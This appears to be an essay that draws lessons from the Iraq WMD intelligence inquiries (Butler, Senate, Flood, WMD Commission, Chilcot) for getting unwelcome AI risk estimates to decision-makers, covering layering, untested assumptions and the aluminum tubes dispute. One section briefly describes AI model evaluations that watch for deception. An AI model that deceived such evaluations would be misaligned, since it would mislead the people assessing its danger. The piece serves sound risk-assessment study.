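# What the Iraq war inquiries teach about getting unwelcome AI risk estimates to decision-makers

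## The Iraq inquiries and the question they raise for AI

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Australia invaded Iraq, with smaller contingents from other countries. Their main public reason was that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, held chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones, in defiance of the United Nations. Intelligence agencies in all three countries believed this, with differing degrees of confidence. After the invasion, search teams found no significant stocks of these weapons. Between 2004 and 2016 several official inquiries examined how governments had been so wrong. The inquirers could read secret papers and question the people who wrote them, and they left an unusually full record of how large institutions handle estimates of danger.

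Some officials had been closer to the truth. Before the war, a few specialists doubted parts of the evidence for the weapons, and others warned that occupying Iraq would be more dangerous than leaders expected. These were unwelcome estimates, meaning assessments of danger, higher or lower than expected, that conflict with what an institution believes or wants to do. They had very little effect. Companies that build advanced AI and their regulators now rely on written estimates of danger too, and the people who write them may also reach a conclusion that nobody above them wants.

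### What an intelligence estimate is

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something a government cannot observe directly, usually because another government is hiding it. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (The Independent, 2004), an edited text of the report by Lord Butler's committee on British intelligence, divides the work into stages. The first is validation, which means checking that everyone in the chain quoted the informant correctly and that the informant could have known the information. In analysis, the reports that pass are grouped into strands, such as one weapons program. In assessment, analysts judge what the strands show together, and the committee saw a risk at this stage of "selection that reinforces earlier conclusions".

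In the United States, the most formal product of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint written judgment on one question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the normal procedure. Executive branch officials, members of Congress or military commanders can request an NIE. Staff write terms of reference, which outline the questions to answer. A national intelligence officer then takes charge of the draft for the National Intelligence Council, the office responsible for NIEs. Subject experts in each agency comment on the draft, and agency representatives meet, sometimes several times, to agree on a text.

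A representative who disagrees argues the case at the meeting and, if the others are not persuaded, may write a dissenting footnote, which readers receive in the same document as the majority's view. The draft then usually goes to other analysts and to a panel of outside experts, whose opinions the estimate summarizes. Finally, the heads of the agencies meet to approve it, typically on the day they receive it. At the time of the Iraq war, the estimate formally belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and chaired this final meeting. Sherman Kent, who headed the estimates board from 1952 to 1967, explained that the agency chiefs could not outvote the director, but any of them could refuse to concur and put an alternative in a footnote. This kind of recorded dissent puts the objection in writing but does not require anyone to answer it.

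The council's vice chairman told the Senate committee that an NIE normally takes three to six months and that 60 days would be very fast. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq took less than three weeks. Senators asked for it, beginning with Richard Durbin on September 9, because Congress was about to debate war and no such document existed. Work had started by September 12. The officers in charge borrowed language from older papers, circulated a draft on September 23 and held one all-day meeting on September 25. The agency heads approved the text on October 1. Nobody sent it to peer reviewers or outside experts. The vice chairman said he could have summoned only "an amen chorus", so he did not think outsiders would have helped.

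Haste is a weak explanation for the errors in the October 2002 estimate. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had made most of the fundamental errors, and passed them to policymakers, well before that month. No one corrected them in the months between the estimate and the war.

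Britain's counterpart is the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where the heads of the intelligence agencies sit with senior officials from the policy departments. *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) describes how interdepartmental working groups, the Current Intelligence Groups, draft the assessment, which the committee agrees on collegially before it goes to ministers. The British system has no tradition of dissenting footnotes, so members settle their differences in the wording. Davies counts groupthink, the drift of a close group toward agreement, among the long-recognized risks of this method. He also points out that after budget cuts in the 1990s, the managers who ran the spies represented the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) in the drafting, a role previously held by the officers who checked whether the spies were reliable.

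Analysts below the committee could write to a superior if they disagreed. Brian Jones, an expert in defense intelligence, did so in September 2002 over a draft of the government's forthcoming dossier on Iraq. He thought Iraq had probably kept making chemical agents, but he had seen no intelligence that showed it. The deputy chief of defense intelligence overruled him, relying partly on a new report that SIS would not let Jones read.

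### What the agencies claimed and what searchers found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of weapons specialists, searched the country and questioned Iraqi officials and scientists. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's report, compares the NIE's judgments with what the team found.

| Subject | The agencies' judgment, October 2002 | Post-war finding |
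|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its weapons program and would probably have a bomb within the decade, if left unchecked | No attempt to rebuild after 1991; the capacity to enrich uranium had steadily decayed |
| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them | No evidence of stockpiles or of mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | No substantial stockpiles; no credible sign of production after 1991 |
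| Drones | Iraq was developing unmanned aircraft, probably to deliver biological agents | The aircraft had no such purpose |
| Missiles | Some missiles exceeded the United Nations range limit of 150 kilometers | Correct |

Most agencies held the nuclear judgment with only "moderate confidence" and based it largely on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminum tubes, which turned out to be for rockets. The biological judgment relied on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

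Butler's committee concluded that Saddam's government meant to resume its banned programs once sanctions and inspections weakened, and that it was continuing illicit research and procurement to keep the option open. "Nothing there" would therefore have been too simple an answer. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt work and destroy stocks. For these reasons, the commission did not blame analysts for suspecting that he had kept weapons, but it did blame them for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence supported the suspicion. It held that they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

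One Australian case shows that a better estimate was possible with ordinary access to intelligence. Flood (2004), in *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies*, compared two agencies that read the same material, much of it American and British. Their judgments matched until late January 2003. Then the Office of National Assessments, which reports to the prime minister, concluded that Iraq must have such weapons, citing the growing evidence that Iraq was deceiving inspectors. The Defence Intelligence Organisation rightly maintained that the evidence was inconclusive. But Flood also doubted that better procedures would have changed the basic belief in the weapons. At best, they might have produced more qualified judgments and put some less likely alternatives before ministers.

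### The inquiries and their limits

Three inquiries reported within about two weeks of one another in July 2004. The Senate committee's staff had spent a year examining the American intelligence and had interviewed more than 200 people. In Britain, Butler led a committee of privy counsellors, senior figures with access to secret papers. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws' in the UK's Iraq* (2004) includes his own account of its findings. Philip Flood, a retired senior diplomat, examined the Australian agencies. The American presidential commission reported in March 2005. Britain's fullest inquiry came last, under Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) summarized its results on the day of publication.

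| Inquiry | Date | Mandate | Headline finding | Outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | July 2004; further reports 2006–2008 | Quality of prewar intelligence and of the agencies' judgments | Most major judgments in the NIE overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them | In 2004, officials' public use of intelligence; the president's daily briefs, which the White House withheld |
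| Butler Review | July 2004 | British intelligence on Iraq's weapons and on other countries of concern, including its use | The public dossier lost the JIC's warnings about thin evidence; no deliberate distortion | The reasons for going to war |
| Flood inquiry | July 2004 | Performance and oversight of Australia's foreign intelligence agencies | Intelligence was "thin, ambiguous and incomplete"; Australian assessments were more cautious than allied ones | Ministers' use of intelligence; the domestic security service |
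| WMD Commission | March 2005 | Why American assessments differed so much from post-war findings | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Chilcot Inquiry | July 2016 | British policy on Iraq, 2001 to 2009 | War was not a last resort; ministers presented the threat with unjustified certainty | Whether the war was legal, which it left to a court |

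The last column matters for following an estimate from the analyst's desk to the decision. The WMD Commission had no authority to study how policymakers used the assessments they received. Its members interviewed policymakers, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. They could read the articles on Iraq's weapons in the President's Daily Brief, the short paper that the agencies give the president each morning. The Senate committee could examine what officials did with intelligence but could not see the briefs, and it admitted that without them it could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgments had reached policymakers properly. As of 2005, no American inquiry had traced the whole path.

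The Senate committee had also split its work into two phases. BASIC (2004), a British-American security think tank, noted that this delayed a full assessment of the White House's role until after the presidential election. The committee published the second phase in parts. It reported in 2006 on post-war findings and on information from Iraqi exiles, in 2007 on prewar assessments of what would follow an invasion, and in 2008 on officials' public statements and on intelligence work in the Pentagon's policy office.

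The Liberal Democrats, Britain's third party, refused to take part in Butler's review because they considered its terms of reference too narrow. Butler replied that the inquiry into the 1982 Falklands war, the model for his own, had not considered whether that war was right either. ASPI (2023), an Australian defense institute, attributes Flood's limited remit to the inquiry's origins and to the parliamentary inquiry that came before it.

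The inquiries' mandates shaped their findings as well as their coverage. Butler, Flood and the American commission all found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. Ellen Laipson, vice chair of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that the commission had put the question too narrowly. Asking analysts whether they ever changed wording under pressure, she argued, misses the strain of working for leaders who openly disdained views unlike their own. The commission partly conceded this, describing an environment that did not encourage skepticism. Its finding is good evidence that nobody ordered analysts to alter a judgment, but much weaker evidence that policymakers' wishes had no effect.

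### Doubts about the weapons, warnings about the occupation

Some of the unwelcome estimates before the war implied that Iraq's weapons were less of a danger than officials believed. Some technical experts thought the tubes suited rockets better than centrifuges, some intelligence officers distrusted Curveball, and Jones objected to the dossier. Other estimates implied that the occupation would be more dangerous than officials believed. Tony Blair, the prime minister, told the inquiry that nobody could have known the difficulties in advance. Chilcot answered, "We do not agree that hindsight is required," and named four risks that British officials had explicitly identified before the invasion: internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaida activity in Iraq.

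New doubts about Curveball never reached Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, even while he was trying to strip weak material from a speech to the United Nations. British ministers knew that American plans for post-war Iraq were inadequate and went ahead anyway. A better channel to the top might have helped Powell, but it would have done little for ministers who already knew of the problem.

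Laipson also wrote that analysts see their core task as warning, and that it goes against their training to suggest that things might be better than they look. Analysts therefore resist a low estimate of an enemy's weapons before any politician has seen it.

An unwelcome estimate can be wrong. Blair also received a warning that Iraq's weapons might reach terrorists if it was invaded. This warning counted against the policy, but Iraq did not have the weapons in question.

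### How AI developers estimate danger

AI developers produce their risk estimates from tests and written argument. A model evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers may ask the system to break into a computer network or solve problems in making a pathogen, or give it a long task and watch for deception. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for and what it does when a result reaches a threshold, such as adding safeguards or delaying release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. In a risk report, the developer gives its argument and evidence about how much danger its models pose. In an external review, a body outside the company assesses that report or its evidence.

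Like an NIE, an AI risk assessment depends on inference. Someone must judge from a model's behavior in tests what it will do when millions of people use it, then summarize that judgment for executives who will not read the test logs. Developers have a large advantage over the intelligence agencies because they can repeat their tests, whereas the United States did not even have an embassy in Baghdad. But developers are also at a disadvantage because they are assessing their own products, and a high estimate of danger can delay a launch while competitors go ahead. A low estimate can also be unwelcome, such as to staff who have argued for costly safeguards or to a company that has told the public its models are dangerous.

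## How a reasonable assumption stopped being tested

In the early 1990s, the guess that Iraq had kept some weapons was sensible. Its government had used chemical weapons against Iran, lied about its programs and obstructed inspectors. The WMD Commission criticized how this hypothesis later "hardened into a presumption". This happened over about a decade, and most of the steps looked prudent at the time.

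### From 1991 to 2002

In November 1990, before the Gulf War, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways to enrich uranium and had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) calls the reaction to this error overlearning, in which people take care not to repeat a painful mistake and so become prone to the opposite one.

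Iraq kept giving analysts reasons to be suspicious. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programs, defected in 1995, and Iraq then admitted to more work on the nerve agent VX than it had declared. In 1998 American tests found traces of VX on fragments of an Iraqi warhead. The same year, inspectors found documents suggesting that Iraq had fired fewer chemical munitions at Iran than they had believed, which meant more might be left. All of this concerned weapons from before 1991, but analysts took it as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things.

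Kamel had also told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programs were moribund. But the public heard that he had described continuing programs. Jervis could not explain why nobody corrected this error, or why the agencies gave so little weight to what Kamel had actually said.

The inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam stopped them from working. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that American agencies had come to depend heavily on them. Afterwards the agencies had only satellite pictures, scattered reports of purchases and informants who had left Iraq. They had also long predicted that Iraq would restart its programs once inspections ended, so they looked for signs that it had, which the committee called "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

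For a while the written assessments stayed careful. In 1997 the agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence estimated that Iraq needed five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, but admitted that it could not tell whether Iraq had started. As late as December 2000, the agencies saw no major steps by Iraq toward rebuilding its nuclear program. Then in 2001 they learned of Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes, and after September 11 critics accused them of failing to "connect the dots". By 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

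By this time, the commission concluded, analysts had reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Such evidence had little chance of reaching them. According to the Senate committee, analysts assumed that informants who denied the programs were lying or ignorant, and valued those who reported activity. Officers who ran informants were instructed to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, on the assumption that the weapons existed. Jervis contrasts this with British intelligence in the Second World War, which worded its questions about a suspected German weapon neutrally so that agents could not tell what London expected to hear. He doubts that a CIA officer would even have reported that a well-placed source had seen nothing.

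Analysts also counted ambiguous evidence as evidence of weapons. They argued that Iraq would buy equipment through front companies only if it wanted the equipment for weapons. But Iraq routinely used front companies for legitimate goods too, partly because the United Nations process was slow and partly because officials could take a cut.

### A theory that gains from every result

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows what goes wrong when an assumption stops being tested. Evidence should strengthen a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false.

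Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. Inspectors are about to search, and the analyst thinks that if the weapons exist, there is a 40 percent chance that the search will miss them. If there are no weapons, the search will certainly find nothing. It finds nothing. The new probability is

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.62

A second empty search of the same quality, independent of the first, lowers it to 39 percent, and a third to 20 percent. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

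An analyst might instead believe that Iraq hides its weapons so well that no search could find them. An empty search is then certain whether or not the weapons exist. The calculation becomes 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), so the probability that the weapons exist is still 80 percent after one search or a thousand. This analyst cannot learn anything from inspections, though the position is consistent.

Treating an empty search as further support is inconsistent. A person's belief before a test must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the first example, there was a 48 percent chance of finding weapons, which would have raised the belief to 100 percent, and a 52 percent chance of finding nothing, which lowered it to 62 percent. The weighted average is 80 percent, where the analyst started. If finding weapons would raise the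 belief, finding nothing must lower it. An analyst who expects to become more confident whatever the search finds should already be more confident, or has made a mistake.

American analysts came close to this mistake. One CIA memo, which Jervis quotes, cited "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors as a sign that Iraq's biological production units were well hidden. The NIE itself said that analysts were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" because Iraq was so good at deception. A reader would infer that the programs were probably larger than the estimate described, but the gap in the evidence might equally have meant that they were dormant. Analysts similarly dismissed Iraq's explanation that its aluminum tubes were for rockets as a cover story, although it was true.

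Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so it was reasonable to think a search might miss hidden weapons. An analyst who was 80 percent sure Iraq had weapons, and who put the chance of a search missing them at 90 percent, would still be 78 percent sure after an empty search. But the 90 percent is also an estimate and needs evidence, such as exposed cases of recent deception. Jervis found that British and American intelligence agencies assumed deception and never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide.

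### The inspectors return

UN inspectors went back to Iraq in November 2002 under a new commission led by Hans Blix. They made about 700 inspections at 500 sites and found no weapons of mass destruction, according to an article in The Conversation about Chilcot's report.

There were respectable reasons to discount the total. Butler's committee noted that the inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the leads Britain gave them. The inspectors were still reporting incomplete cooperation. Blix told the Chilcot inquiry that he too had believed at the time that Iraq retained such weapons.

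The results at sites that the agencies had named in advance are harder to discount. The NIE identified a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a plant for making biological agents, but inspectors found no sign of such work there. Even if Iraq had weapons elsewhere, this counted against the sources and reasoning that had led analysts to that building. The Senate committee found that analysts instead attributed the result to inexperienced inspectors and Iraqi deception. The CIA responded similarly when nuclear inspectors accepted Iraq's account of the tubes.

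Chilcot found that in Britain the JIC's assessments were "the benchmark" for judging both Iraq's denials and the inspectors' reports. Ministers were therefore using the estimate to judge the evidence that should have tested it. On March 17, three days before the invasion, the JIC's chairman was still advising Blair that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and the means to deliver them. William Ehrman, then director general of intelligence at the Foreign Office, told the inquiry that his team had received no contradictory intelligence until the last days before the war, apparently not counting the inspectors' searches that had found nothing.

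Butler's committee called the lack of interest in the inspectors' results "odd". *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis's (2017) review of Chilcot's report, lists it among the puzzles that Chilcot left unsolved, especially for the final month, when Saddam was at last cooperating. Although Jervis otherwise rejects political pressure as the main cause of the failure, he suspects that American intelligence officers had realized by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious work on the question. He acknowledges that this is conjecture and is less sure that it holds for Britain.

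### How uncertain judgments became a firm one

The chemical estimate shows how a judgment can grow while the evidence under it hardly changes. The WMD Commission's account gives this sequence:

| Date | What American agencies judged | What they admitted or relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Iraq kept staff, data and hidden equipment, and could restart limited production within weeks if sanctions and inspections ended | No reporting to confirm production |
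| 1999 | 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agent, and ingredients for perhaps 200 more | Gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks |
| October 2002 | 100 to 500 tons, much of it added in the past year; production under way again | The 1999 estimate, Iraq's presumed capacity and satellite images of trucks |
| November 2002 | Production of blister and nerve agents | "Almost no information" on the stock's size, composition or location |
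| January 2003 | 100 to 500 tons | The October judgment repeated |

The 2002 estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile started at the highest figure in the 1999 estimate. To set the new upper limit of 500 tons, analysts considered how much Iraq had held before the Gulf War and how much it could deliver. These figures described what Iraq might have been able to do with chemicals that nobody had accounted for.

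The claim that production had restarted came mainly from the trucks. In the late 1980s Iraq had used a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, when it moved chemical weapons. In the spring of 2002 analysts saw such trucks at ammunition depots and reasoned as follows:

1. The trucks mean that Iraq is moving chemical weapons.
2. There are so many shipments that the weapons must already be with the army's supply units.
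3. If so, Iraq has added to its stock within the past year.
4. If so, Iraq has restarted production.

Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure of each step, provided that the previous one is correct. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. Iraq might also have restarted production without using the trucks. If the analyst gives that a 20 percent chance whenever the chain fails, the chance that production restarted is 0.41 + (0.59 × 0.2), or 53 percent. The conclusion is only slightly more likely than not, even though each step is probable. The NIE stated without qualification that Iraq had begun production again.

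In Conclusion 4, the Senate committee called this layering: analysts build a judgment mainly on earlier judgments, without carrying forward the uncertainty of each. The committee considered it legitimate, and often useful, to build on earlier judgments as long as readers can see how the doubts accumulate, but readers of the NIE could not. The first judgment was also wrong. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply. The tankers could have been carrying water or standing by for fires.

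Even the apparent rise in activity may not have been real. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, with a large expansion in March 2002, the month analysts began to notice more trucks. Nobody had photographed Al Musayyib regularly before then, so analysts had no earlier level of activity for comparison. Many of them did not know that the coverage had changed.

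Informants added little. The agencies rated none of the human reports on chemical production "highly reliable" and only six "moderately reliable". One informant described a factory making castor oil that could be used for the nerve agent sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, but they explained away the error by supposing that the factory could make both. Another informant, a defector, claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognized this as absurd but kept the parts of his story that they found believable.

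Analysts also layered judgments about one subject on judgments about another. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq held large stocks until reports arrived of mobile biological weapons factories. "Much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence," a CIA analyst told the commission, referring to chemical and biological warfare. The biological reports came from Curveball, so his fabricated account supported two of the NIE's main judgments.

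Jervis partly defends the reasoning. A government that makes one kind of banned weapon is more likely to be making another, and several weak reports can add up to a strong case, as they do in science. But the reports have to be independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the weapons exist, then receives a report that is twice as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. The probability rises to 67 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises it to 80 percent. If both reports come from the same informant, it should stay at 67 percent.

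Intelligence services in nearly every country, including countries that opposed the war, appear to have believed that Iraq had the weapons. Jervis takes this as evidence that political pressure was not needed to produce the belief, and he is probably right. It is much poorer evidence that the belief was well founded, because services exchange reports while protecting the identity of their informants. A service that receives such a report may be unable to tell whether it comes from a new informant or from one whose account it already has. German intelligence held Curveball and gave the Americans summaries of what he said. The defector who described the absurd weapon reached the CIA through one foreign service after two others had questioned him, and one of those two had decided that his information on events after 1991 was not credible.

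### The challenge that nobody ordered

The American agencies already had ways to challenge a judgment like this one, by setting up a red team, a group assigned to argue against the prevailing view, or appointing a devil's advocate. In Conclusion 3 of its report, the Senate committee found that they did neither, because the presumption that Iraq had active programs was so strong that nobody saw a need. It found no sign that any analyst, collector or manager had tried to question that presumption. In Conclusion 5, the committee put part of the blame on managers, from immediate supervisors up to the Director of Central Intelligence, for not pressing analysts to test their assumptions. It thought the managers likely shared those assumptions. Procedures like red teams can't protect against an assumption that everyone in charge shares if they are used only when someone in charge has doubts.

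Chilcot described an "ingrained belief" among British officials and intelligence staff that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capability, that it was determined to preserve this capability, enlarge it if possible and eventually acquire a nuclear one, and that it could hide all this from inspectors. Because they believed Iraq could hide its capability, the inspectors' results did little to weaken the other two beliefs. Chilcot concluded that the intelligence should have been challenged and was not. Tim Dowse, former head of counter-proliferation at the Foreign Office, told the inquiry that officials' readiness to challenge their own assumptions "broke down" over Iraq.

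The Senate committee called the problem groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis coined the term in the 1970s for when members of a group make bad decisions because each tries to conform to what they take to be the consensus. The committee listed four symptoms in the Iraq work: examination of few alternatives, selective gathering of information, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalization.

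Jervis thinks the label "groupthink", taken literally, is "simply incorrect". Janis was describing small, close-knit groups whose members draw comfort and confidence from one another's approval. Much of the work on Iraq was done by people working more or less alone, or by large groups whose membership kept changing. Agencies were also willing to fight openly over the tubes and the drones. Jervis grants that the committee was using the word loosely, for a general climate in which people drew confidence from one another, and he sees some truth in that. But people often agree because they have good reasons to, and he suspects that successful estimates show as much agreement as failed ones.

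The criticism is fair, and it affects the remedy. There is plenty of evidence that the agencies considered few alternatives and explained away awkward facts, but much less that colleagues silenced one another. If conformity had been the cause, encouraging people to speak up might have fixed it. Analysts who argue freely about tubes and drones but all assume that Iraq has the weapons need someone to make them write down that assumption and what evidence would count against it.

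### Would a better estimate have mattered?

Jervis thinks the wrong answer prevailed because it was far more plausible than the right one. Saddam had wanted weapons of mass destruction, had used them and had the money and staff to make more. The true story was bizarre. His scientists had dumped some anthrax near one of his palaces and could not account for it because they were afraid to tell him. He wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, and by late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack. Jervis doubts that this account would have convinced anyone before the war, and he notes that nobody proposed it, not even the war's opponents.

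Jervis concludes that better methods would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. Analysts using them would have judged that Iraq probably, but not certainly, had active programs and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. They would also have acknowledged that this judgment rested more on Iraq's past behavior than on recent evidence. He compares the case to one that could win a civil suit but not a criminal trial. Flood had reached a similar view of the Australian agencies. Jervis does think luck played a part. Without Curveball, and without one CIA analyst who decided early that the tubes were for centrifuges, he argues, the biological and nuclear judgments would have been much less alarming.

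He also thinks that President Bush would have gone ahead anyway. No honest estimate could have promised that Saddam had given up for good, and Bush said afterwards that he would have made the same choice. But Jervis argues that only the belief in growing Iraqi arsenals overcame the reluctance of many Democrats, Labour members of Parliament and Colin Powell. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, conceded in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* that Congress might not have authorized the war if it had received correct information. The Democratic vice chairman, John Rockefeller, went further. In his statement in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), he said that Congress would have refused "if we knew then what we know now".

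These remarks are weaker evidence than they look. Both senators were imagining a correct estimate, but Jervis's improved estimate would still have been that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction. And by July 2004, politicians who had voted for the war had strong reason to blame the intelligence.

A better reason to think that less certainty would have mattered is that the inspectors could then have changed people's minds. Suppose that in October 2002 one reader was 95 percent sure that Iraq had the weapons and another was 60 percent sure. Both thought that a winter of inspections had a 40 percent chance of missing weapons that existed. After the inspectors found nothing, the first reader would still have been 88 percent sure in March, while the second would have dropped to 38 percent.

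## The aluminum tubes: a correct technical dissent that changed nothing

In March 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy aluminum tubes. Iraq wanted about 60,000 of them, each 81 millimeters wide and 900 millimeters long, made of a very strong alloy called 7075-T6. The agencies soon got samples from a seizure overseas. United Nations sanctions banned Iraq from having tubes of this alloy more than 75 millimeters wide, because they could be used in machines that enrich uranium. So the purchase was illegal whatever Iraq wanted the tubes for.

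Those machines are gas centrifuges. Operators feed uranium gas into a cylinder, the rotor, which spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier uranium collects near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the center slightly richer in the lighter kind that a bomb needs. The rotor has to be strong enough to withstand the spinning.

The CIA decided within weeks that the tubes were most likely for rotors. In April 2001 the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, thought a use such as rocket casings was more likely, and by August it had published the dimensions of a particular Iraqi rocket. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) sided with Energy. Analysts could measure the tubes, whereas most questions about Iraq's weapons depended on what Saddam intended. The WMD Commission called the dispute "largely a technical one" in which the critical facts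 were "known or knowable".

### A rocket of the same size

The rocket the Energy Department had identified was the Nasser 81, Iraq's ground-launched copy of an Italian air-to-ground rocket, the Medusa. Iraq had declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1996. Its tubes were made of the same alloy and had the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as the ones Iraq was now ordering.

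The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) accepted that Iraq could use the tubes for rockets but thought it highly unlikely. They saw the alloy as a sign of nuclear work, although Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in rockets. They also thought the price was suspiciously high, at up to $17.50 a tube according to the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). But an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube, even without Iraq's strict specifications.

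Part of the CIA's confidence came from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army organization responsible for judging foreign conventional weapons. Its analysts said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets because the walls were too thick and the tolerances (the permitted deviations from the ordered size) were too tight. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, or the tolerances of the Nasser, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. They told the commission that they had never received Energy's report and had no access to the inspectors' records. The commission explained that they were used to Soviet weapons and "did not do their homework". The CIA had accepted the mistaken judgment of the government's official rocket experts and overruled its official experts on nuclear technology, who were right.

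One CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications from Italy to see whether a rocket of this type needed such precise tubes. In early September 2002 the CIA turned down the request because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

### Whether the tubes would have worked in centrifuges

Energy had a harder time arguing that the tubes were unsuited to centrifuges, because a rotor made from them would have enriched some uranium, though badly. The centrifuge that Iraq built before the Gulf War, with German help and carbon-fiber rotors, had four to five times the capacity. To make enough uranium for one bomb a year with the tubes, Iraq would have had to build and run 10,000 to 14,000 machines. The size of the order was also odd for a centrifuge program, though not for rockets, which an army uses up by the thousand. Each tube was long enough for two rotors, so Iraq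 was buying enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, which could have supplied eight to ten bombs a year. Energy pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

The CIA's analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. Iraq could not make carbon-fiber rotors without foreign experts, but it had built old-fashioned centrifuges with aluminum rotors. The tubes also resembled two early centrifuge designs, named after their inventors, Beams and Zippe. The Energy Department answered that Beams had never got his machine past the pilot stage and that Zippe's walls were much thinner. The CIA had a point about Zippe, since his published report gives no wall thickness. But even the CIA's analysts read the report as allowing for walls of 1.0 to 2.8 millimeters, which is thinner than the 3.3-millimeter walls of Iraq's tubes.

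The tolerances were the CIA's best evidence. Energy agreed that they seemed stricter than a simple rocket required, but they were looser than Iraq's own earlier centrifuges had needed. To use the tubes as rotors, Iraq would probably have had to machine the walls thinner, which would have wasted the precision it had paid for. Energy suggested that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign weapon often ask for more precision than they need. After the war, Iraqis gave the Iraq Survey Group a similar explanation. They said that their rockets scattered, a feared superior wanted quick results, and engineers tightened the specifications hoping this would help. The group also found evidence that fit this explanation less well. For example, Iraq accepted lower-quality homemade tubes for the same rocket in the last months before the invasion.

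Tests of the tubes' strength did not settle the dispute. One former senior official told the commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". A CIA contractor first spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the NIE reported this as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges. In January 2003 the contractors ran tests at higher speeds, and the first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not separated tube failures from equipment failures. The contractors then issued a correction, which the CIA took to show that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Department of Energy did not accept this.

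The CIA had also asked a panel of outside centrifuge experts to compare the two explanations. The panel read documents the CIA gave it, heard a briefing from each side and looked at sample tubes. In September 2002 it concluded that the tubes suited centrifuges and did not suit rocket casings, although rocket casings were outside its members' field.

Reasonable analysts could have disagreed if they considered only whether the tubes suited centrifuges. Comparing centrifuges with rockets should have decided the matter, because a tube that would work poorly in a centrifuge and exactly matches a rocket the buyer already makes is probably for the rocket.

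### "Most agencies believe"

At the September meeting to agree on the NIE, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the agency that interprets satellite pictures both sided with the CIA and DIA on the tubes. Energy and INR dissented. The NIE therefore presented the centrifuge explanation as the view of "most agencies". An NSA official told the commission in 2004 that his agency had taken no position, though people at the meeting remembered it agreeing.

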